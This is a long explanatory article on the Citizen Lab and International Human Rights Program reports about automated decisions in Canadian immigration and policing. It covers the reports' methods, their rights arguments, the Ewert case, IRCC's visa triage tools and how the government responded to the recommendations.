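# Citizen Lab's reports on automated decisions in Canadian immigration and policing: "Bots at the Gate" and "To Surveil and Predict"

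## The two reports, their authors and how they were researched

Two research groups at the University of Toronto published reports in September 2018 and September 2020 on Canadian public bodies that use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. *Bots at the Gate* (Gill and Molnar, 2018) covers immigration and refugee applications, and *To Surveil and Predict* (Robertson, Khoo and Song, 2020) covers the police. Both are mainly works of law. The authors described what they could learn about the software that was in use or coming into use, then asked which rights it might breach under Canada's constitution and international human rights law.

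Two University of Toronto groups jointly published the reports: the Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy, and the International Human Rights Program (IHRP) at the Faculty of Law. In *Bots at the Gate: An Update*, written two years after the first report, law student Tsui names the university's Information Technology, Transparency, and Transformation Lab as a third partner on that report.

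### The Citizen Lab and the IHRP

Ronald Deibert, a professor of political science, founded the Citizen Lab and still directs it. The lab became known for tracing spyware, software that an attacker plants on someone's phone to read messages and follow the owner's movements. One of its best-known cases dates from 2018, the same year as *Bots at the Gate*. The lab found that Saudi Arabia had used NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to spy on Omar Abdulaziz, a permanent resident of Canada and a confidant of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi (Deibert, 2026, *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*).

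The IHRP publishes reports on human rights abuses in Canada and abroad, and gives law students practical work through legal clinics and fellowships. It advocates for migrants, refugees and people in immigration detention, among others, according to Molnar's *A Human Rights Analysis of Automated Decision Making*, a set of slides on the federal government's website. In the slides, she places the first report at the intersection of migration, technology and human rights, so each partner brought part of the expertise.

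The lab already studied how companies and state agencies share personal data and who holds them to account for it, so government software was not wholly new ground, though it differs from spyware on dissidents' phones. Molnar gave a simpler reason for the work in *U of T's Citizen Lab, international human rights program explore dangers*, a University of Toronto article about the launch. She said nobody had yet done a human rights analysis of these technologies, which she found "kind of bonkers". She and her colleagues wanted to reach the government with recommendations early.

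Samer Muscati, then director of the IHRP, told the university that the project was unusual for both groups because it dealt with potential harm rather than past violations. He saw this as an advantage because officials can change a system more easily while they are still designing it. The focus on potential harm also limits what readers can conclude from the report. Unlike a spyware investigation, which ends with an infected phone and a known victim, *Bots at the Gate* documents no equivalent case in Canada. It relies on legal reasoning, government plans and what had gone wrong in other countries.

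Molnar said at the time that the team hoped to look next at other federal uses of automation, including in criminal justice. *To Surveil and Predict* took up that subject two years later, although most of the police services in it answer to cities and provinces. Like the first report, it looks ahead, and Robertson and colleagues call their approach "forward-looking" because Canadian police had made relatively little public use of the technology. They analyse tools they considered to be on the horizon as well as tools they could confirm.

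### The authors and Deibert's part

Petra Molnar and Lex Gill wrote the 88-page *Bots at the Gate*, which came out on 26 September 2018. Molnar was then a technology and human rights researcher at the IHRP, and Gill was a research fellow at the Citizen Lab.

"To Surveil and Predict" was published on 1 September 2020 and is about twice as long as the first report. Kate Robertson, its first author, was a criminal defence lawyer and Citizen Lab research fellow who had been a prosecutor in Ontario. Cynthia Khoo, also a research fellow at the lab, was a technology and human rights lawyer. Yolanda Song practised civil litigation and was an unpaid research associate at the IHRP. All three were lawyers, and most of the report is about law. The analysis of rights takes up about eighty pages, while the technical primer takes up four.

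Members of each team reviewed the other team's report. Khoo reviewed *Bots at the Gate*, and Molnar and Gill reviewed *To Surveil and Predict*. The second report had nine other outside reviewers, including law professors, practising lawyers and staff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. None came from a police service, so the review tested the report's legal argument more than its account of how police work.

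Deibert directed the lab when both reports appeared but wrote neither. The acknowledgements of the 2020 report list him as its supervisor and one of its reviewers. The findings and legal arguments therefore belong to the five authors, except where he has put his own name to them.

Deibert made his statement on the day the first report came out, in the International Human Rights Program's press release, *Canada's Adoption of AI in Immigration Raises Serious Rights Implications* (2018). He said that the government ought not to be "test-driving" autonomous decision systems on some of society's most vulnerable people. It should certainly not do so, he added, before it had algorithmic impact assessments, which are studies of what a system is likely to do to people, that the public could review, and a framework for using the tools that put human rights at its centre. He was objecting to experimenting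 on vulnerable people at all, and also setting a minimum for a government that went ahead anyway.

Deibert and Molnar also wrote an opinion article for the *Globe and Mail*. According to the Citizen Lab's *Ottawa's Use of AI in Immigration System Has Profound Implications* (2018), they warned that without oversight the use of AI "threatens to create a laboratory for high-risk experiments". They also argued that automated decisions can rely on stereotyped markers, such as a person's appearance, religion or travel history, which builds bias into the technology.

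He has said less about the two subjects in his more recent statements. In October 2025 he signed an open letter against the federal government's short "national sprint" consultation on AI policy. The letter, which the Citizen Lab lists among its news, concerned AI strategy as a whole.

Deibert's written testimony for a House of Commons subcommittee on 12 March 2026 is about transnational repression, in which governments reach across borders to silence critics, but a few lines concern Canada's own agencies. Deibert noted that the government planned to use AI widely in its departments to improve efficiency. He wrote that research by the lab and others had shown that AI in predictive policing and immigration cases "can further entrench preexisting prejudices and racial biases". He asked the government to consult the communities that AI affects and to regulate its use, particularly by public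 agencies.

The two reports support that sentence only as a claim about what can happen. Neither team measured the results of a working Canadian system, and neither could have done so with the methods it used.

### How the researchers gathered their evidence

For the 2018 report, Gill and Molnar read public statements, records, policies and drafts from the federal immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), and from the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for most of the federal government. They compared what they found with similar projects in other countries, including Australia and the United Kingdom.

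The examples of harm that had already occurred came from foreign cases. Two of them appear in the University of Toronto article. In the United States, the immigration enforcement agency had set an algorithm to justify detaining every migrant at the border. In the United Kingdom, the government wrongly deported more than 7,000 students for allegedly cheating in English tests; in many of those cases, human analysts later contradicted the automated voice analysis. These examples show that governments can misuse such tools or trust them too much, but they are weaker evidence about Canada, where the software, the law and the officials are different.

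To learn more about the Canadian systems, the IHRP and the Citizen Lab filed 27 requests under the federal Access to Information Act in February 2018. The Act requires federal bodies to release their records on request, unless it lets them withhold the records. The researchers were still waiting for answers when the report came out seven months later, and Molnar said they hoped to update the text once the documents arrived.

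Molnar complained to the university that officials spoke of "high risk" and "fraudulent" applications without defining either term. Gill and Molnar had no internal records that might have settled what the terms meant in practice, so they went through the kinds of decisions a person faces on the way into Canada and asked how automating each one might affect that person's rights.

Lowenstein and McKenzie, two law students who went along, describe three days of meetings the team held in Ottawa with government departments, agencies and members of parliament around the report's launch. The team used the meetings mainly to present the report and argue for its recommendations.

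In November 2018, Robertson and colleagues sent requests to a wider range of bodies, 24 in all: ten municipal police services, seven provincial ministries, and seven federal departments and agencies, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Provincial and municipal bodies fall under provincial freedom-of-information laws, which work much like the federal Act. The initial requests covered 1 January 2013 to 1 November 2018, according to the Citizen Lab's web page of the records it received. The researchers often had to accept a shorter period during the negotiations that followed.

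Nearly every request led to bargaining, with officials seeking to narrow the question or asking for fees, which Robertson and colleagues call "often exorbitant". Many police forces claimed privilege, a legal ground for keeping a document secret, and others produced no records. Some files closed early because of a misunderstanding. In other cases the researchers would have had to apply for a fee waiver or appeal to a regulator. They paid some of the smaller fees and obtained records from several jurisdictions, but some requests were still open when the report was published almost two years later. Some records arrived too late to use, and the lab posted those as well.

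These difficulties affect how reliable the report's picture of Canadian policing is. The findings are solid where a force confirmed that it had a tool or a document showed it. A force's silence is much harder to interpret, because the force may have had nothing to disclose or may have withheld what it had. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that other services may be using such software without the public's knowledge, so their inventory is best taken as a minimum. It also covers some regions more fully than others, because the police services and provincial ministries that received requests were all in British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan and Ontario. Montreal's police and the municipal forces in Manitoba and the Atlantic provinces received none.

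The team filled some of the gaps by reading police board minutes, procurement notices, press coverage and records that earlier requesters had obtained. They also held eight formal interviews with nine people, four of whom represented law enforcement. The other five were lawyers, human rights or racial justice advocates, and community service providers.

The authors did not formally interview people as targets of police technology. They explain that they could not responsibly consult vulnerable people on the scale this would have required, and that the advocates they spoke to come from the communities concerned and work in them every day. That is a fair reason, but it means readers learn about those communities' experience largely at second hand.

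The lab, the IHRP, the Law Commission of Ontario and the Criminal Lawyers' Association hosted a closed symposium in Toronto on 22 March 2019, where more than 60 people discussed automated decisions in criminal justice. Participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. The discussions informed some of the analysis, but outside readers cannot tell which parts.

### Legal and technical terms

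An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person or assists the official who makes it. The term is broader than "artificial intelligence" because it includes systems that apply fixed rules written by a programmer, as well as those that use machine learning, in which the software derives patterns from past cases. Zyfi (2023), in *Probing automation in Canada's immigration processes*, presents a definition that covers technology that replaces a human decision-maker and any information technology meant to support one directly, for instance with a recommendation.

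Triage means sorting applications by apparent complexity or risk before an officer decides them. In The Logic's *Bots in the bureaucracy*, a spokesperson for the immigration department said the purpose of triage is to move routine applications faster and give complicated ones a more thorough review. He stressed that the algorithms never reject an applicant or recommend a rejection. Even so, this kind of triage seems to fit the definition Zyfi presents, because it supports the officer's work on the decision. How much legal weight it carries depends on how far the sorting influences what the officer does next.

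Robertson and colleagues use "algorithmic policing" to mean police software that tries to predict crime or automates surveillance. The surveillance software, such as a camera system that reads licence plates, need not predict anything.

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms has been part of the constitution since 1982. It protects individuals against the state, including immigration officers and the police, through rights such as equality, liberty and freedom from unreasonable searches. Governments can limit these rights, but they must be able to justify the limits in court.

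Procedural fairness concerns how an official reaches a decision. The official must let the person know the case against them, give them a chance to answer it, and be impartial. The duty is more demanding when more is at stake, so a person facing deportation can expect more than someone who wants a tourist visa. An official can breach this duty even when another official might properly have reached the same result.

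In judicial review, a court checks whether an official decision was lawful, reasonable and fairly made. If it was not, the judge normally sends it back for someone else to decide rather than deciding the application afresh. This is often the main way into court for people whom the immigration department has refused. In policing, a judge most often considers whether a search or an arrest was lawful during a criminal trial. Robertson and colleagues point to the difficulty this creates for people whose rights the police violate but who are never charged, because they have no trial in which to raise the violation.

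## The human-rights argument the reports make

Both teams argue from four premises, though neither presents them as a list. The premises are that immigration officers and police make serious decisions about people with little protection, that software learns from data that record past discrimination, that the state must judge each person individually, and that people cannot challenge a decision if the tool behind it is secret. Gill and Molnar conclude that automating immigration decisions "threatens to violate" human rights law, and Robertson and colleagues conclude that algorithmic policing "has the potential to violate" it. Some premises are stronger than others, and they do not all apply to the same software.

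### Grave decisions and weak protection

At worst, an error in an immigration decision can lead to torture or death. Gill and Molnar worried most about two kinds of application, because people fleeing violence often use them as a last resort and because the government had asked companies in 2018 about an AI tool for both. A humanitarian and compassionate application is a request to stay in Canada on grounds of hardship, which an officer decides largely by discretion. A pre-removal risk assessment is a check, before deportation, on whether a person would face persecution, torture or death if returned.

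Molnar listed the lesser harms in an article for the magazine Policy Options, including months or years in detention, long family separations, interrupted work or studies, and heavy costs. She considered the protection weak because courts give immigration officials a good deal of latitude, the procedural safeguards are thin, and non-citizens have fewer resources to defend their rights.

In policing, the harm tends to build up in stages. Robertson and colleagues describe how a Black or Indigenous person is more likely than a white person to be watched by police, then to be searched or arrested, then to be charged, and finally to spend longer or harsher time in custody. Wrongly flagging someone at the first stage can therefore affect every later stage. Even a conviction without a prison sentence can cause someone to lose a job or affect their immigration status.

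The first premise applies to human officers as well as software. An officer working alone can make a fatal mistake, and the stakes are much lower for a tourist visa than for a refugee claim. Delay also does harm, as Molnar acknowledged when she described a system "plagued with lengthy delays". The premise is a good reason to demand more care as the stakes rise, but the argument needs its other premises to address whether software would make more mistakes than officers do.

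### Data that record past discrimination

Police records show what the police did as well as what offenders did. Robertson and colleagues cite a 2019 study of street checks in Halifax, which found that police were six times more likely to target Black people than white people. They also cite a *Toronto Star* analysis, which found that from 2008 to mid-2011 police documented more young Black and brown men in each of Toronto's 72 patrol zones than lived there.

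An invented example shows what can happen when a program learns from such records. Two districts each have 1,000 offences a year. Out of habit, the police send 20 officers to the first district and 10 to the second. Each officer makes five arrests a year, so the police record 100 arrests in the first district and 50 in the second. A program trained on those arrests will rate the first district as having twice as much crime.

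If the force assigns its officers in proportion to the forecast, it again sends 20 to one district and 10 to the other. The next year's arrests then match the forecast, which makes the program seem right. If the force instead moves five more officers each year to the district with the higher forecast, arrests go to 125 and 25, and then to 150 and none. The second district still has 1,000 offences but no longer appears in the data. The force still makes 150 arrests a year, so moving officers has changed whom it catches without increasing the total.

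American research suggests that the danger is real. Robertson and colleagues describe how Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, to drug offences in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. A member of the Calgary police also told an interviewer that proactive work in an area skews the city's data, because more calls come from the places where the police have sent people.

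Removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because other details can stand in for it. In the United States, a postal code often does, since past housing discrimination separated neighbourhoods by race. Poor people are also more visible in official records because they deal with more public agencies and spend more time in heavily policed places.

The right at stake is equality, under section 15 of the Charter. A government practice breaches it if, in purpose or effect, the practice draws a distinction on a protected ground, such as race or disability, and perpetuates disadvantage. The person affected does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Courts have added citizenship status to the protected grounds, which matters for immigration, but they do not yet generally recognise poverty as one.

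The evidence on immigration data is thinner. Tsui cites a 2019 CBC News report that border officers ordered secondary inspections far more often for travellers from the Middle East, Africa and the Caribbean than for those from the United States or Western Europe. A program trained on such choices could learn to repeat them. The loop would work somewhat differently from the one in policing, because a visitor who is wrongly refused cannot show that she would have obeyed the rules, and the refusal stays in the data as correct.

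It may be better to correct biased data than to halt a program that uses it. Vancouver's police took this view when they trained their forecasting program only on break-ins reported by the public. In the invented example, if residents of each district report 300 offences, the program receives equal figures wherever the officers are. But Robertson and colleagues point out that some communities report less crime to the police, or find that the police take them less seriously. If residents of the second district report only 150 offences, the program will underestimate the crime they suffer.

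Correction also involves a choice about what counts as fair. Robertson and colleagues discuss COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its makers designed it to be equally accurate for Black and white defendants, yet it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Another invented example shows how both can be true. A program assesses two groups of 100 people, and 60 per cent of those it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group, 40 people reoffend, and the program flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly. In the second, 16 reoffend, and it flags 20, eight of them wrongly. Among people who never reoffend, the program has wrongly flagged a third of the first group but only about a tenth of the second. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and the people the choice affects rarely have a say.

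Robertson and colleagues go further and say that unbiased, reliable inferences from historic police data are "in all likelihood, impossible". This is convincing for records of stops and drug arrests, which depend heavily on where officers look. It is less convincing for burglaries, which victims often report themselves. The case for testing and correcting a program that predicts burglaries is stronger than the case for ruling it out.

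### *Ewert v. Canada* and the duty to check

Three months before *Bots at the Gate* came out, the Supreme Court of Canada decided a case about risk scores in prisons. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. He challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. According to York University's *Ewert v Canada* (2018), a "high-risk" label can lead to segregation and a poorer chance of parole, while low-risk prisoners have better access to rehabilitation.

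Ewert won on statutory grounds in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). The prison statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate, and seven of the nine judges held that this information includes risk scores. The service had known for years that its risk tools might be culturally biased and could have done the research, but it kept using them without checking. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, the service had said in 2005 that it would do this work, and courts relied on the promised review when they dismissed an earlier case of Ewert's.

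The two dissenting judges read the statute more narrowly. In their view, "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age, criminal record or behaviour, and the service only had to record test scores correctly. They thought Ewert should have asked a court to review particular decisions that relied on the scores. According to a plain-language summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff, the majority declared that the service had broken the law but did not overturn any decision about Ewert, so he would still have to ask for those reviews.

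All nine judges rejected his Charter claims. His equality claim failed because he had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment of them. On the liberty claim, he had not shown that using the tools was unconnected to the government's aims.

Molnar cites Ewert in her slides for the idea that the duty of accuracy may depend on the particular case and applicant. Robertson and colleagues infer that a court could find a breach of equality if someone did produce evidence that a tool overestimates a group's risk. That inference is reasonable, but the duty of accuracy in Ewert comes from a statute about prisons. It does not bind immigration officers or the police, so the case applies to them only by analogy.

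The difference in who had to prove what may help the reports' argument more than the analogy does. The prison service had to show under the statute that it had taken reasonable steps to check its tools, while Ewert had to prove under the Charter that they had harmed him. A prisoner is badly placed to gather data on thousands of others, and an applicant or suspect who alleges that a government program discriminates would face the same difficulty.

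### Judging the individual

"To Surveil and Predict" argues that a statistical forecast cannot justify taking away a person's liberty, whether through detention, arrest, refusal of bail or a sentence. A forecast describes what tends to happen among people with similar records or in a certain place, but the Charter requires reasons that concern the particular person. The same rule applies when officers use no software. They may not detain a man merely because of his ethnicity or the street he is standing on.

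The reports' test is whether the police would have detained or arrested the person without the forecast, with everything else the same. If not, the detention may breach the Charter. Suppose software predicts break-ins on a street, and an officer sees a man sitting there in a parked car. If she would have driven past without the forecast, the forecast is her reason for stopping him. But if he were instead trying the door handles of other people's cars, she would have grounds to stop him anyway.

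The test would be hard to apply in practice. A forecast can make ordinary behaviour look suspicious, and the officer may sincerely believe afterwards that the behaviour was her reason for acting. The test also does little about where police go. In the example of the two districts, the extra officers may have good grounds for every arrest, because they catch people in the act. The unfairness is that no extra officers were sent to catch offenders in the other district, which is a question of equality.

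A stronger objection is that some decisions are predictions by nature. A judge deciding bail has to estimate whether the accused will return to court or commit another offence, and a well-tested program might estimate this better than the judge can from experience. In Ewert's case, the Supreme Court required the prison service to check its risk scores but did not forbid them. The premise is therefore strongest for stops and arrests, where the officer needs a reason to suspect the particular person, and harder to apply to bail or parole.

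The 2018 report makes a similar argument but has no such test. Many immigration decisions depend on whether an officer believes a refugee's story or thinks a marriage is genuine, as VICE's *Experts Warn of the Creep of AI in Canada's Immigration System* notes. Gill and Molnar feared that software would miss the details that decide such cases. Their concern is persuasive for a pre-removal risk assessment, which concerns one person's history and the danger in one country. It is less persuasive for tourist visas, since Canada already uses nationality to decide who needs one.

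### Surveillance, privacy and protest

Robertson and colleagues object to surveillance software, such as facial recognition and social media monitoring, mainly because it threatens privacy and the freedoms of expression, peaceful assembly and association. Facial recognition can identify people in a crowd who would once have been anonymous. People who suspect that police are reading their posts may stop posting or avoid certain groups. The Black Legal Action Centre, which the team interviewed, said that monitoring activists was "silencing because you're so scared".

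The federal police have said that they analysed social media to predict whether crime might occur at a demonstration and to decide whether to send more officers. Robertson and colleagues doubt that monitoring peaceful events like this, before anyone has done anything wrong, is necessary or proportionate. Police can reply that the posts are public and that they have to plan for large crowds, but Robertson and colleagues answer that people who post publicly still do not expect the police to collect and analyse everything they write. Necessity and proportionality are the right standards, but they allow some monitoring where police have specific evidence of a threat.

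In immigration, privacy can conflict with equality. Molnar notes a tension between collecting as little data as possible and as much as possible, when either might prevent harm. For example, a department may need to record applicants' ethnicity to check whether its program treats ethnic groups differently, though it would otherwise have good reason not to hold that information.

### Secrecy and the right to challenge

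To challenge a decision, a person has to know that software played a part in it. She also needs the reasons for her own result, and she or her lawyer needs enough access to the tool to test whether it is reliable.

In immigration, this follows from procedural fairness. VICE describes one of the 2018 report's examples, in which a program flags an application as "potentially fraudulent" and so prejudices a claim for protection. If the officer sees the flag and the applicant does not, the applicant cannot answer it, and the officer may no longer have an open mind. In policing, a defence lawyer cannot question an undisclosed forecast. Robertson and colleagues connect secrecy with due process, including an accused person's right to make a full defence, and with the right to a remedy.

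Molnar told a parliamentary committee that it is often hard to know why human officers decide as they do, and argued that automation "muddies" such decisions further, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. However, she concedes in her slides that automated systems may in some cases make decisions more transparent, regular and easier to explain. A department can record every factor that a simple program uses, which it cannot do for an officer's hunch. The fourth premise is therefore mainly an argument for disclosure, which a government could provide without giving up the software.

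One possible objection to full disclosure is that it would help dishonest applicants or criminals evade a tool. Both teams accept some limits on disclosure. Gill and Molnar would allow exceptions for privacy and national security, and Robertson and colleagues would let independent experts examine some source code in confidence. Neither arrangement would give an applicant what she most needs, an explanation of her own result. Source code alone would not show her which fact in her file had counted against her.

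Later evidence supports this premise better than any of the others. *Fair process* (2025), a Canadian law thesis, finds that courts have struggled to review automated immigration decisions for procedural fairness. Molnar warned in 2018 that nobody knew how courts would apply procedural fairness to such systems.

### Biased officials and unproven harm

The most common defence of automation is that human officials are biased and inconsistent too, and the 2018 team agreed that they are. Lowenstein and McKenzie, its two law students, wrote that human decisions in immigration are often "inconsistent, flawed, or biased" and that the report was not meant to prevent automation. Gill and Molnar say that "careful and critical use" of the technology could benefit both applicants and the immigration system, in a passage reproduced in the International Human Rights Program's *Excerpts from "Bots at the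 Gate"*.

The concession weakens any claim that people should make every decision unaided, but it strengthens the second premise. If officers' past decisions were biased, a program that learns from those decisions starts with biased data. A faulty program can also affect every file it processes, not just the files one prejudiced officer handles. But a department can test and fix one program more easily than it can retrain hundreds of officers. To find out whether a particular tool reduces harm, someone would have to compare the errors officers make with and without it.

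The reports also document little harm from Canadian systems. This is a serious weakness if the claim is that a particular program breaches the Charter. Ewert's equality claim failed for lack of this kind of proof. The lack of evidence matters less if the claim is that governments should test their tools before relying on them. In his case, the prison service broke the law by failing to check its scores, even though nobody had proved them wrong. The reports make a good case for a similar duty in immigration and policing, where waiting for proof could lead to a wrongful deportation or arrest.

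### Tools that can only approve

Immigration officials told the 2018 team that they wanted to use automation to find "easy yeses", not to keep people out. If a tool can approve an application or pass it to an officer, but can never refuse it or recommend a refusal, the first premise has less force because the tool cannot itself send anyone back to danger. The third premise also has less force, because the state takes nothing away from a person because of a forecast.

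If officers used to approve applicants from some countries more readily, a program trained on their decisions may approve those applicants quickly while equally qualified people from elsewhere wait. Section 15 of the Charter protects equal benefit of the law as well as equal protection from harm, so unequal access to a faster service could raise a Charter issue.

The fourth premise applies to applicants the tool does not approve. An officer who knows that the program has passed over an application may look at it more sceptically, and the applicant cannot tell whether this happened. Jagannathan reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that no comparable independent review has examined whether the newer AI triage system produces uneven outcomes. Such a review would need to compare approval rates and waiting times for similar applicants from different countries, and check whether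 officers refuse more of the remaining applications when they know how the program sorted them.

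## Immigration: what the 2018 report asked for and what the government did

Gill and Molnar found that the Canadian government had been experimenting with automation in immigration decisions since at least 2014. It was developing "predictive analytics" to do some of its officials' tasks and help them assess some immigrant and visitor applications. The first *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* from IRCC, the immigration department, puts the start in 2013, when the department founded a centre for advanced analytics. In 2017 the department's senior managers approved a plan to use AI to write rules for sorting visitor-visa applications.

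In April 2018 the government asked industry where AI could help with legal research, prediction and trend analysis in immigration, according to Policy Options' *Responsibly deploying AI in the immigration process* (2018). Gill and Molnar found that the proposed pilot, an "Artificial Intelligence Solution", included humanitarian and compassionate applications and pre-removal risk assessments, the two types of cases that worried them most.

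A request for information does not commit a government to buying anything. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a February briefing note for the department's minister, lists no tool for either kind of case among the key projects. The note is not a full inventory, but it includes even a chatbot for staff. The use of AI that the authors feared most does not seem to have happened.

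### The seven recommendations

Gill and Molnar addressed seven recommendations to the federal government. By late 2026 it had met none of them in full.

| Recommendation | Status in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a complete, detailed and continuing report on all automated decision systems in immigration | Partly met | A public federal AI register has existed since November 2025, but its entries are incomplete. |
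| Freeze new systems until existing ones comply with government-wide rules | Not met | IRCC kept introducing tools, and the rules exempt many older systems. |
| Adopt binding rules for all new and existing federal systems | Partly met | The Directive took effect in 2019, with exemptions for older and national-security systems. |
| Create an independent oversight body | Not met | Departments assess their own systems under rules that the Treasury Board sets and enforces. |
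| Create a public method for deciding which processes suit experiments with automation | Partly met | The Algorithmic Impact Assessment grades each system's likely impact, but no grade rules a system out. |
| Make source code public by default, except for privacy or national security | Partly met | Departments must release custom code that the government owns, with broader exceptions than the authors proposed. |
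| Launch a task force on automated decisions and human rights, with academics and civil society | Not met | The government appointed an AI task force in 2025, but for a national AI strategy. |

The federal register of AI uses is the clearest advance. The minister responsible for the Treasury Board published it on 28 November 2025, and it covers over 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Each entry describes the system's purpose and whether the government or a vendor built it. Officials assembled this first version from existing records, including impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. Government of Canada (2025) acknowledges that some entries are incomplete.

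*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register. Almost a quarter did not specify what data the system used. Few explained how staff learned to interpret a tool's results or recognise its mistakes, and many described error-prone tasks such as classification without mentioning error. The paper concludes that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability". Because it examined only the entries, its findings concern what the public can learn about the tools, not how well they work. A person whose visa IRCC has refused would learn little from the register about her own case.

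Scassa is more favourable in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. She considers a federal register significant because there are few precedents, and notes that the government did not intend the first dataset to represent the final product. The government promised in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* that the register would cover how developers trained each model and looked for bias. It set a deadline of the end of 2026 for a second version, and reported in June that a draft was on schedule. But even a complete AI register could leave out automated systems that use only rules written by staff, and the 2018 recommendation included those systems.

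The task force is a weaker match. Its 28 members and more than 11,000 other Canadians contributed to a 30-day consultation in October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). The consultation produced calls for transparent governance and risk-based regulation. But it covered AI policy for the whole country, whereas Gill and Molnar wanted a body to study how automated government decisions affect people's rights.

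Matthew Green, a member of parliament, read a witness at the House of Commons ethics committee a passage from the report about refugees whom an error could expose to torture. He asked whether Canada had a legal or moral duty to remove technology that made such errors more likely, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In a brief to the committee on immigration, *Techno-Centric Evolution of Discretionary-Decision Making in Canadian Immigration Law*, the lawyer Mario Bellissimo commended IRCC for modernising a system "bulging at the seams" but warned against relying on technology to solve its problems.

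No legislation has followed. Two digital bills were before Parliament in July 2026. Government of Canada (2026) describes one as protecting consumers' data and the other as regulating social media and some chatbots. Neither description mentions the government's own decisions.

### IRCC's tools and its defence of them

IRCC says its automated systems save officers time on routine files but never refuse an application or recommend a refusal. In its briefing note, the department describes the tools as "facilitative" and says they approve straightforward cases, distribute work, summarise files and identify applications that may need more checking. The department similarly said in 2018 that officers always made the final decision to deny an application, according to Castanet's *AI use breaches rights*.

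The assurance appears to be policy, not law. IRCC cites section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act as its authority to use automated systems "to make a decision or determination", and mentions no exception for refusals when describing the section. If there is none, a future minister could withdraw the assurance without asking Parliament to change the Act.

For example, to triage visitor-visa applications, IRCC runs machine-learning software on its past decisions to find patterns that can help it recognise routine cases. It then uses the results to write "if-then" rules. An invented example is "if an applicant has visited Canada before and left on time, approve her eligibility." The department says it reviews the rules for possible bias before using them. It also considers systems that keep learning on their own generally unsuitable for these decisions, because their reasoning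 can be hard to explain or reproduce.

The system compares each new application with the rules and sorts it by complexity. For some straightforward applications, it can approve eligibility, which means the person meets the requirements for the visa. If the system does not approve eligibility, an officer has to assess it. Admissibility is separate and covers reasons to keep someone out, such as a serious criminal record. An officer makes the final decision using the eligibility result.

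The department introduced the system in 2018 for online applications from China and India. *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) reports that by 2020 it also had a system for applications made in India through a visa application centre. In January 2022 IRCC updated the China and India models and added a third for every other country.

Automation has since spread to other programs. IRCC began using it for spouses and partners already in Canada in 2021, for visitors extending their stay in 2022, for working-holiday and similar permits in 2023, and for spouses and partners overseas in 2024. According to an internal count in the IRCC strategy, the department's automation has assessed more than 7 million applications. That figure does not show how many applications the software approved or how often it was wrong.

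IRCC launched the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool in 2023 to look for fraud. It uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed that someone tried to misuse a program, for example with a forged document. Staff use those patterns to pick out new applications that may need verification. According to the IRCC note, the department does not share the tool's results directly with the officer deciding the case, and the tool does not automatically flag anyone's file. This separation is meant to stop officers from refusing people simply because software has singled them out.

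It is a sensible precaution, but it does not address bias in the records. Officers confirm fraud only in the files they investigate, so if they scrutinized one country's applicants more closely in the past, honest applicants from that country could face more checks and delays now.

Chinook, the best-known of the department's programs, simply rearranges an applicant's information so that an officer can read it more easily. IRCC says that journalists have wrongly described it as AI, and that it neither makes nor recommends decisions. On that account, the charge that a machine refuses visas is wrong, but Chinook's layout may still affect what a busy officer notices, as the layout of an ordinary spreadsheet could.

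### What the Directive requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the federal government's internal rules for automated decision systems. Under the April 2023 text, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it uses a system. The assessment is a questionnaire about matters such as the system's design, its data and the kind of decision involved. An earlier version had 51 questions about risk and 34 about ways to reduce it, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

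The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I, where the effects on people are slight, brief and often reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and often permanent. A tool for pre-removal risk assessments would presumably belong at Level IV, because a deportation can end in death. The department would have to consult at least two outside experts and publish their review or a summary of it, leave the final decision to a person, and get approval from the Treasury Board. At the two lowest levels, software may decide without a person's direct involvement, so IRCC's policy on refusals is stricter than the Directive.

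Above Level I, departments must tell people in plain language that they use automation in the decision. They must also give anyone they refuse a meaningful explanation, including the system's role and the main factors behind the result. An applicant needs an explanation of her own case to challenge a refusal, and this requirement comes close to providing one. Its usefulness depends on how specific the department is, since an explanation like "Your application was not routine" would give her almost no information.

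The rules have large gaps. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they apply to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones only after a significant change. The original China and India models began before that date. The Directive also excludes national-security systems, although the guide encourages departments to follow as much of it as they safely can. That exclusion could matter in immigration because officials screen some applicants for security reasons.

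The Treasury Board Secretariat began its fourth review of the Directive in 2024. It consulted on proposed changes until 8 January 2025 and planned to publish the revision in late spring, according to GCcollab wiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The proposals in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) include new wording on how departments publish their assessments. The scope guide is dated June 2025.

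### How much credit the report can claim

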